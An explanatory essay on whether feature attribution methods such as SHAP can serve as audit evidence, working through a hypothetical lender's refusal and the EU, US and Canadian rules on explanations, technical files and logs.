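# The Limits of Feature Attribution as Evidence in AI Audits

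## What feature attribution reports and what an audit examines

Feature attribution methods are used to explain a machine-learning model's output for a single input. They give each feature of the input (a person's income, a word in a text, a pixel in an image) a number for its contribution to that output. Organisations in lending, healthcare and public services use these numbers to justify decisions to the people affected and to demonstrate compliance, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). An audit of an AI system has a wider scope, because the auditor checks the system against requirements, many of which concern how people built it: where they got the data, how they tested the model, and who signed off on its use.

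A hypothetical lender scores loan applications with a model. Its staff gathered several years of past applications, removed some, and labelled each of the rest as repaid or defaulted. Its engineers trained the model on most of the labelled cases and tested it on the others. The model takes only two features, fewer than a real one would: income and existing debt. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of repayment. A manager then set a cutoff of 0.45, and the lender grants loans only to applicants who score at least that. A new applicant scores 0.38, so the lender refuses the loan.

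When the applicant asks why, an analyst at the lender runs SHAP, the most widely known attribution tool, and gets +0.04 for income and −0.16 for debt.

### Where the two numbers come from

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. They distinguish it from interpretability, which is a property of the model itself, and from causal analysis. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, so the −0.16 does not prove that debt makes people default.

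SHAP does the splitting with the Shapley value, a rule from a 1953 paper on cooperative games. In the original setting several players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum (Σ) runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature *i*, the empty set included. The other symbols are:

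- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature *i*, the number that SHAP computes or estimates.
- d is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S.
- The exclamation mark is the factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1 by convention.
- v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the output when feature *i* is known as well.

The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in output when feature *i* is added to the features already in S. The left-hand bracket is a weight equal to the probability that, if the features are added in random order, exactly the members of S come before *i*. The whole formula gives the average change in output from adding *i*, taken over all possible orders of the features.

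For the refused applicant, the calculation uses four values of v. The score is 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.55 with income alone, 0.35 with debt alone, and 0.38 with both. The two features can be added in two orders, so each weight is one half.

| Order of arrival | What income adds | What debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05 | 0.38 − 0.55 = −0.17 |
| Debt, then income | 0.38 − 0.35 = +0.03 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
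| Average | +0.04 | −0.16 |

The two averages sum to −0.12, the difference between the applicant's 0.38 and the starting value of 0.50. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and the starting value, a property that Lundberg and Lee (2017) call local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Each feature's average differs from its effect in either order, though, because income and debt interact slightly in this model. Knowing both lowers the score by 0.02 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley rule assigns half of that 0.02 to each.

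The rule is appealing because Shapley proved that it is the only way to divide a payoff that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players receive equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. Lundberg and Lee extended the result to explanation methods that approximate a model's output by a starting value plus one term per feature. They showed that any such method that departs from Shapley values violates either local accuracy or a condition on how scores respond when a model changes.

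The number of values of v needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added feature. Two features require four values and twenty require more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. There is a fast exact algorithm for models made of decision trees, but for other models the software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

### The background dataset

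The theorem takes v as given, so someone has to supply it. A credit model cannot accept an application with the income left blank, so to work out the score when only debt is known, SHAP software keeps the applicant's real debt, fills in incomes from a set of other people (the background dataset), runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. According to Hwang and colleagues, the official SHAP tutorials widely use a sample of 100. The 0.50 that the lender's analyst started from is the model's average output over such a sample, so it depends on who is in the sample as well as on the model.

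Hwang and colleagues stress that a different background defines a different quantity, not a better or worse estimate of the same one. Suppose the analyst had compared the applicant only with people whom the lender approved, and their average score was 0.70. The scores for income and debt would then have to sum to −0.32 instead of −0.12, for the same applicant and the same model. Changing the background can also change each input's share of the total. Sarpong and Commey give a small case in which a model multiplies its two inputs and both inputs are 1. Each input gets a score of one half when the reference is two zeros, but if the reference sets the first input to 1, the first gets 0 and the second gets all the credit.

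*Do not explain without context* (2021) shows the effect on credit-scoring data. It computes SHAP values for one applicant against all applicants, then against defaulters only, then against people who repaid, and the importance of the variables changes with the group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing a background that fits the contrast somebody wants explained. A customer with a new account and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with people in a similar financial position than with average customers, many of whom own homes and have held accounts for years.

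I don't consider any of this a defect in SHAP. Explaining why a value is 0.38 requires something to compare it with, and the background dataset provides that comparison. But in the lender's case, an employee of the lender chose the dataset, and the two scores contain no record of that choice.

### LIME, saliency and counterfactuals

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. For the refused applicant, LIME would generate a few thousand artificial applications by altering the real one and have the model score each. It then weights each artificial application by its closeness to the real one, with weights that fall off exponentially in the squared distance, and fits a small linear model to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The user decides how quickly the weights fall off and how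 many features the linear model may contain. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the original model is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear summary.

Gradient saliency measures how steeply the model's output changes with each feature at the applicant's exact position. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) developed it for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They keep the trained network's weights fixed, take the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, and draw the sizes of the derivatives as a map. This requires only one backward pass through the network. For the lender, the result would be two slopes, one for income and one for debt. Slopes do not add up to the score the way Shapley values do, and a feature that matters a lot can have a slope near zero if the output is nearly flat around the applicant's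 position.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement of which values led to an outcome and which other values, all else equal, would have led to a different one. Such an explanation contains no scores for features. In the paper's example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan that they would have got with £45,000. The lender's applicant might be told that £3,000 less debt would have raised the score to 0.45. Usually there are several such statements, since a higher income might have had the same effect. The smallest change is not always the most useful one, because the applicant may be unable to make it.

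All of these methods start from a trained model and an input, and Shapley methods also need the background dataset. A separate procedure produces these post-hoc explanations after training, so how well they match what the model computes has to be checked separately. Even a perfect match would support only limited conclusions. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, part of the documentation for a commercial attribution service, warns customers that each attribution covers only one prediction and that attributions alone cannot establish whether a model is fair or of good quality. It advises them to examine the training data and evaluation metrics too.

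### What an audit is

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it shows that a set of requirements, the audit criteria, has been met. ISO wrote the guidelines for areas such as quality management but allows their use elsewhere with suitable care. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) adopts a recent book's definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. Both definitions require something to check against. For the lender, this could be a discrimination statute, a supervisor's rules on model testing, or its own written policy on who may change a cutoff.

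The example involves four parties. The lender is the developer and the party being audited, which ISO calls the auditee. The auditor gathers the evidence and reports on it. A regulator makes or enforces the rules and may demand the report. The refused applicant is the affected person, who wants a reason and perhaps grounds for a challenge. These parties want different things from an explanation, so two scores and a plain sentence about debt might satisfy the applicant but be of little use to the auditor.

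Diakopoulos describes an audit as a source of information that others have to act on, and ties its value to the auditor's independence. Under ISO's guidelines, an organisation conducts first-party audits on itself, customers or others with an interest in it conduct second-party audits, and independent bodies or public authorities conduct third-party audits. If the team that built the credit model reviews its own work, Diakopoulos would rather call the result an evaluation or an assurance exercise. Much current practice does not meet this standard of independence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes, finds that most of the audits it covers have no external, independent auditor, and that more than half of the documents do not specify an auditor's role.

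Auditors' independence is further complicated because the organization being audited often pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI companies, proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit work. It also recommends that every audit report state its scope, its level of assurance and the reasoning behind its conclusions. A lender that hires a consultancy to endorse its credit model creates the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale.

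### What makes evidence usable

Financial auditors have worked on questions of audit evidence for longer than anyone in AI, and their rules carry over fairly well. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of American public companies. It does not bind auditors of credit models, but its tests are a good guide to what an auditor can do with a SHAP score.

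The PCAOB defines the relevance of evidence as its relationship to the assertion being tested. The −0.16 is relevant to the assertion that this applicant's debt lowered the score, but not to the assertion that the engineers tested the model on cases that were not in its training data. Under the same standard, quality includes relevance, and more evidence of one type cannot make up for its poor quality. If the lender provides SHAP scores for ten thousand applicants, the auditor learns much more about the model's behaviour but still has no evidence about the test set.

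Evidence also has to be complete. When a company produces the information itself, the PCAOB expects the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or else the controls that protect them. The two are easy to confuse. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) write in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that "Integrity is not coverage", and they cite a provider of verification services that checked its own published records. The provider had to exclude 82 of 3,413 public web addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A digital fingerprint of a truncated page is authentic, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page.

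The same problem could arise even if the lender is honest. Suppose it gives the auditor a file of training applications unchanged since the day of training. If staff removed some applications before saving the file, the file is genuine but doesn't show the removals. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record carry a statement of scope covering whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. A training file with that statement would be far more useful to an auditor than one with only a signature.

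Independence from the party under examination also matters, for the evidence as well as the auditor. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained second-hand. Auditors may question employees, but the answers alone are not enough to support a conclusion about whether a control works. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection, and give the lowest grade to a system's own account of itself.

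The lender's two scores do poorly on this test as they stand, because the lender's own analyst ran the tool and picked the background dataset. An auditor can fix much of this by rerunning SHAP, a procedure financial auditors call reperformance, and by trying several background datasets. One strength of attribution as evidence is that it is easy to repeat, so an auditor who can query the model does not have to take the lender's word for the result.

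### Three kinds of access

How much an auditor can repeat or inspect depends on the access the lender grants. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish the following kinds of access, with partial forms between the first two.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. At the lender, this means submitting made-up applications and reading the scores. LIME works under these conditions, and so does the general-purpose version of SHAP if the auditor has a background dataset. An auditor without applicant data has to get that dataset from the lender or invent one.

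White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights, internal activations and gradients, and train the model further. Gradient saliency requires at least the gradients. For a simple credit model, an auditor with this access could read the complete calculation that turned an income and a debt into 0.38.

Outside-the-box access covers the information around the model. Casper and colleagues list training data, source code, documentation, methodological details, deployment details and internal test results. For the lender, it would include the original applications, the script that filtered them, the instructions for labelling them, the log of model versions and the record of the decision on the cutoff. This access can range from a short summary sheet about the model to the full archive of the project.

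An auditor may have one kind of access without another, such as every weight in the model but no documents, or many documents but no way to run the model. Diakopoulos points out that access may also have to come from more than one organisation, because many companies deploy models that somebody else developed. If the lender had bought its model from a software vendor, the vendor would hold the training data and the lender would hold the record of the cutoff. People disagree about which kinds of access auditors should have.

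### Five questions for the lender

Suppose the auditor has rerun SHAP with a sensible background dataset and obtained the same +0.04 and −0.16. The calculation used only the model's input-output behaviour, the applicant's income and debt, and the background dataset. If two lenders' models computed exactly the same function, but one lender had labelled its training data carefully and the other carelessly, SHAP would give the same applicant identical scores at both, as long as the background datasets matched. The auditor therefore has to consult the lender's staff and records to answer the following questions.

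The auditor needs the original applications and the rule for removal to see which applications the staff dropped before training. The staff may have removed incomplete forms, or everyone who had moved house within the year. People whom the lender refused in the past are probably missing too, because they never received a loan and so have no repayment history to label.

An audit examines who labelled the defaults in the training data and how they did it. One clerk may count a payment as a default when it is thirty days late, while another waits for ninety. An outside contractor may have done the work from a one-page instruction. The model learned from whatever labels it got, and an attribution score of −0.16 for debt doesn't show whether those labels were right.

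If test cases leak into the training data, so that the same applications appear in both sets, the lender's accuracy figure is too high. The auditor can find the duplicates only by comparing the two sets, because no feature, such as income or debt, marks an application as a duplicate. Attribution can expose a different problem, also called leakage. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An explanation there would list the ID as a reason for the prediction.

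An auditor needs to know which version of the model made the decision. If the lender retrained its model between the refusal and the applicant's complaint, the analyst may have explained the new model instead of the one used to refuse the loan. A rerun score other than 0.38 would show that something has changed, but a score of 0.38 would not prove that the version is the same, because two versions can give one applicant the same score and differ on thousands of others. A dated log linking each decision to a model version would show which one was used.

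SHAP explained the applicant's score, but the lender refused the loan because that score fell below 0.45, a cutoff set by a manager. With a cutoff of 0.35, the same applicant would have received the loan, and the SHAP values would still have been +0.04 for income and −0.16 for debt. The counterfactual about £3,000 of debt does depend on the cutoff, but it doesn't show who chose or approved the figure, on what grounds, whether they had the authority to do so, or what alternatives they considered.

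## What regulators require to be documented

Regulators also ask several of the auditor's questions, or soon will. EU law requires a company in the lender's position to tell a refused applicant the reasons for the decision. It also requires the company to keep a file on the system's data, design, testing and later changes for an authority to inspect. Discussions of "explainable AI" often treat these two requirements as one. Feature attribution can help explain the decision to the applicant, but it supplies very little of what the file must contain.

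### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The older of the EU's two rights to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this includes a right to have one's own case explained, which lawyers had disputed for years.

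The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The company claimed trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. A list of factors and their weights resembles a feature-importance report in form, and an Austrian court found in 2019 that this one did not let the customer understand how the company had calculated her score. The company disclosed nothing further, and when the customer tried to enforce the judgment, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what a sufficient explanation would contain.

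The judges answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much a change in the customer's data would have changed the result.

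That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender would follow it almost exactly by telling its applicant that £3,000 less debt would have raised the score to 0.45. The SHAP scores fit less well because they don't show what would have changed the outcome. The applicant could at least learn from them that the model used both income and debt, and the Court requires companies to make clear which personal data they used.

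An explanation must be clear, and it must also describe the calculation "actually applied". The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer, including a score, suggested very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that if the Vienna court confirmed this difference, the company would have to explain it. A lender that uses SHAP to explain decisions to applicants therefore needs to know that the SHAP values reflect what the model computed, and that its analyst ran SHAP on the version of the model that made the decision.

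The Vienna court wanted the customer to be able to check the explanation herself. Its expert proposed giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have given her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. An auditor would ask for much the same things. The Court of Justice did not make the expert's proposal the standard for what an individual must receive. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. Member states may not decide this in advance with a general rule favouring trade secrets, as Austria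 had done.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer (the organisation using an AI system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that scores people's creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

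Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right is available. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions what the newer right adds but concludes that it can still be useful. Article 86 adds most clearly to the GDPR right when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reviewed every low score and then refused this applicant, the lender could argue that the decision was not solely automated and so fell outside the GDPR right. Article 86 could still cover the decision because it rested on the system's output.

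A SHAP explanation would not fully satisfy Article 86 either. The lender would also have to state that it refuses applicants who score below 0.45 and say whether an employee looked at the application before the refusal went out. These facts describe the system's role in the procedure and cannot be calculated from the model.

### The technical file

The second demand applies to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities enough information to assess it. The lender built its own model, so it is both provider and deployer. If it had bought the model from a vendor, the vendor would normally have to draw up the documentation, and the lender would still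 have to give the applicant an explanation.

An official would rarely study this file before a lender starts using a credit-scoring model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The lender would assess its own compliance, and an outsider might read the file only if an authority later requested it, perhaps after a complaint.

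*Annex IV*, as the European Commission publishes it, lists the minimum contents of the file in nine points. Some cover general information, such as the system's intended purpose and version, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after release. Points 2, 3 and 6 concern how the provider built the system, how it performs and what has changed. Suppose the lender submitted an attribution report to cover these three points, with SHAP scores for thousands of applicants and a ranking of the features.

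| Annex IV item | What the provider must document | Could an attribution report supply it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Development methods and steps, including use of third-party tools or pre-trained systems | Not at all | Different procedures can produce the same model |
| 2(b) | General logic, design choices and their rationale, what the system optimises for, relevance of parameters, trade-offs | Partly | Scores bear on the relevance of inputs but give no reasons for choices |
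| 2(c) | System architecture and computing resources | Not at all | Scores describe outputs, not components or hardware |
| 2(d) | Training data: provenance, selection, labelling, cleaning | Not at all | Needs the data and records of its handling |
| 2(e) | Assessment of human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Partly | Attribution can be one such measure, but not the assessment |
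| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance and how the system will stay compliant | Not at all | Scores cover the existing model only |
| 2(g) | Validation and testing, metrics, possible discriminatory impacts, signed and dated test reports | Not at all | Scores contain no test results or signatures |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Not at all | Concerns protection of the system |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable risks, oversight, interpretation of outputs | Partly | Helps with interpretation, not with accuracy by group |
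| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | Not at all | One version's scores contain no history |

The case for attribution under 2(b) depends on what "the relevance of the different parameters" means. To a machine-learning engineer, parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, which SHAP does not normally score. If the phrase refers to inputs such as income and debt, which seems the more natural reading in a document for regulators, a ranking of features would be a reasonable contribution. But 2(b) also requires the provider to record its key design choices and the reasons for them, which a ranking would not supply. For the lender, those choices arguably include the cutoff of 0.45.

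Attribution fits more clearly under 2(e) and point 3. The lender could show its loan officers a SHAP chart beside each score as a technical measure for interpreting outputs. The chart would be part of the product, so someone would still have to describe it in the file and assess whether officers needed it or something else.

Of the requirements that attribution does not meet, it comes closest to meeting item 2(g), which covers metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. Attribution can raise a suspicion of discrimination. In a bigger model than the lender's, a large score for postcode might lead an auditor to ask whether postcode was a proxy for ethnicity. But to measure the impact, the auditor needs error or refusal rates for different groups, calculated from test data. The lender could include SHAP among its tests and file the output with the other results, provided that the people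 responsible dated and signed the report. The SHAP output would not show which other tests they ran, or whether they ran them before the launch.

Items 2(d) and 6 correspond most directly to what the auditor wanted to know about dropped applications, labels and model versions. Under 2(d), the lender would have to explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned its past applications, which should show whether a default meant thirty days late or ninety. But the wording is fairly loose. The provider must give only "a general description" of the datasets, and only where relevant. Item 6 covers relevant changes, and the provider initially decides which changes are relevant. Of the items in the table, only 2(g) expressly requires responsible people's signatures, so a file could include the reasons for the 0.45 cutoff without naming the manager who approved it.

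The European Union's amending regulation lets small and medium-sized firms, and a somewhat larger class called small mid-caps, provide the same Annex IV elements on a simplified form. The Commission has to design the form, and notified bodies have to accept it. How much an auditor could learn from a small lender's file will depend on how much detail the form requires.

### Data governance and logs

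Annex IV requires a description of the data, and Article 10 requires providers to develop high-risk systems on training, validation and testing datasets that meet the Act's quality criteria. If a system involves no training, the criteria apply only to the test data. Providers must also set up practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights.

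Checking for bias often requires sensitive data. The lender cannot compare refusal rates across ethnic groups unless it knows, or can estimate, applicants' ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such information. The 2026 amendments put the conditional permission to use it for this purpose in a new Article 4a. The provider must record why the sensitive data was strictly necessary and why other data, such as synthetic data, would not have worked. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

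The deletion rule protects applicants but makes later audits harder. Two years later, an auditor may find a report that the lender tested for ethnic bias and fixed any it found, but no data to repeat the test. The auditor would have to rely on the records of the test or collect new data.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, with a level of traceability appropriate to its purpose. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial edition of the Act, these logs should help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system's operation.

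For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, Article 12 also requires the logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring. According to an engineering guide from the aai-institute, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The guide connects Article 12 with common engineering practices, such as giving each dataset a unique identifier and each training run an ID that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model.

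A lender that followed the guide could tell the auditor which version it used to refuse the applicant and which data its engineers had trained that version on. A lender that logged only the time and the score might claim that such a log was appropriate to the system's purpose. That claim looks weak to me, because a substantial modification is hard to notice in a log without versions, but the article does not explicitly mention version numbers.

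### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers cited delays to technical standards and to the creation of national authorities. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

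Many existing systems may never come under these duties. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender launched its model in November 2027 and did not change the design, it would not need an Annex IV file. Someone might still have to show that the design had not changed, and the best evidence would be a history of changes, which point 6 requires only from providers who are not exempt. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, because the providers and deployers of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

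The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is in a chapter of the Act that the EU did not postpone. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though the GDPR right is available now.

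### The unfinished standards

Much of the detail that the Act leaves open will come from technical documents called harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but under point 7 of Annex IV a provider that applies none of them must describe in detail how it meets the requirements.

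Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards, and the work is late. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional shortcut that lets them publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it does well in the enquiry stage, when national members and other interested parties comment on it. They then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

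EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems, is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The standards body EVS describes it as one of the first in a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Publication alone does not create the legal presumption, because the European Commission first reviews whether it can cite a standard in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

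The logging standard matters more for traceability. The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026. As of June 2026, neither this draft nor the international logging standard developed alongside it was final (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). A company designing its logs then had to guess what the finished standards would require.

The process has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's maladministration watchdog, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations do this work. This matters for audits because committees outside the legislature may decide whether a credit model's log has to name the version.

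### Guidance in the United States and Canada

American banks face much looser expectations. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which banks had based their model checks on since 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

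SR 26-2 mentions interpretability in its discussion of conceptual soundness, one component of the validation a bank does to check whether a model is fit for use. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but write that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models "may be more practical" for others. This distinction is sensible because a validator can check a traditional scorecard against economic reasoning about who repays loans, but can do little of that with a model made of several hundred decision trees.

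A bank could cite this passage to support using SHAP in place of theory, although the agencies do not define interpretability measures or name any. The passage does not excuse the bank from examining how the model was built and what data were used, because the same section describes validation as assessing and documenting the model's design, including key assumptions and data selection, as well as its construction and testing during development. When a vendor withholds code or data, the Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice to understand the model's design and development data.

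The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance has no counterpart to Annex IV. It has a short paragraph on the benefits of documentation and describes keeping an inventory of models as common industry practice. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce content such as text) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider both new and changing quickly. For now, a bank's own risk management has to cover them. The OCC bulletin announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including these systems.

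Canada's federal banking supervisor, OSFI, has taken a broader approach in Guideline E-23 on model risk management, which treats AI and machine-learning methods as models. The guideline was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It sets out expectations for each stage of a model's life: rationale, data selection, development, review, deployment and retirement.

### Does any rule require a particular method?

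Neither the EU provisions nor SR 26-2 names SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method. People still disagree about whether some of the rules require one in practice.

I think the EU AI Act allows providers to use feature attribution but doesn't require it. The best argument that it does require attribution starts from Annex IV. A provider has to assess the technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs, and has to document the relevance of parameters. For a complex model, it is hard to see how a provider could do both without some post-hoc method, and attribution is the most familiar. But a provider could choose a model simple enough for users such as loan officers to follow directly, or conclude that clear instructions and training meet the need. The annex refers to the measures "needed", which leaves the choice open. Some researchers have scored explanation methods against the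 Act's requirements, but a high score would not make a method compulsory. Legislators can be specific when they want to be, as New York City's were in requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The Court of Justice also left the choice of method open. It ruled that disclosing an algorithm alone is not enough, and said a national court might accept an explanation of how changing the data would affect the result. A lender could satisfy the GDPR with a counterfactual, a well-written account of a simple scorecard, or perhaps attribution scores with enough context to make sense of them.

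A larger disagreement concerns what an explanation must contain. BEUC argues that an explanation under Article 86 should let consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, including biased data or a failure to validate the system properly, and it has asked for official guidelines to that effect. If regulators agreed, a refused applicant would be entitled to some of the information that the Act otherwise reserves for authorities. The lender would have to include facts about its data and testing, which SHAP cannot provide. On a narrower reading, the lender could describe the model's role, give the main reasons for the refusal and keep the rest in the technical file. This reading better fits the wording of Article 86, which covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but no court has yet had to decide between the two.

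## The case for accepting explanations as audit evidence

No rule obliges the lender to use SHAP, but financial firms have widely adopted it for credit risk and anti-money laundering work, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). Some researchers also treat its output as audit evidence. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) says that TreeSHAP, the fast, exact version for models built from decision trees, has become close to a default for explaining one common type of fraud model and provides "the type of evidence an auditor requires".

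### What an auditor gains from attribution

Feature attributions are quick to compute. TreeSHAP's running time doesn't double with each added feature, so an auditor with access to a tree-based credit model could explain every refusal the lender made in a year, rather than just a handful. Requests for training data or internal emails take longer, and what the auditor receives depends on what the lender kept and is willing to hand over.

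The general-purpose versions of SHAP also work on any model that accepts inputs and returns a number. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) applies the same SHAP tool to a conventional tree model and to language models asked to judge credit risk without training for that task. The study treats the language models' written reasons for their answers as unverified claims and checks them against the SHAP scores, so attribution serves as the more objective of the two kinds of evidence.

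An auditor can use attribution to catch a model relying on an input it should not use. Suppose a vendor sells the lender a larger model that accepts forty fields and states in the documentation that the model ignores marital status. When SHAP uses a background dataset, an ignored field always gets a score of zero. If the auditor computes the scores exactly and marital status gets a nonzero score, the documentation is wrong.

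Attribution can even expose a mistake in the data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, trained a model to predict deaths on American health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later ones. In the test data for 2011 to 2014, they deliberately changed body weight from kilograms to pounds. They then attributed the model's error for each person, rather than its output, to the features. In the altered years, weight stood out as a source of error among people who had died. It did not stand out among survivors, because the model treated higher weight as protective, so the inflated figures only made its correct predictions more confident. The test needs known outcomes, so the lender could run it only on past borrowers, but it could reveal a mistake that nobody had noticed and that a development file would therefore not mention.

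A refused applicant could learn from the lender's complete Annex IV file how staff labelled defaults several years ago, but not whether income or debt had lowered the score. An auditor checking whether the lender gives applicants honest reasons has to examine explanations, because they are the subject of the audit.

Supporters also appeal to the mathematics. *SHARC* (2026), which concerns the models banks use to calculate capital, argues that the Shapley conditions correspond closely to regulators' demands for completeness, consistency and a breakdown with no remainder. Having no remainder is a real advantage, but "complete" here means only that the parts add up to the total, which can be true even when somebody has left evidence out.

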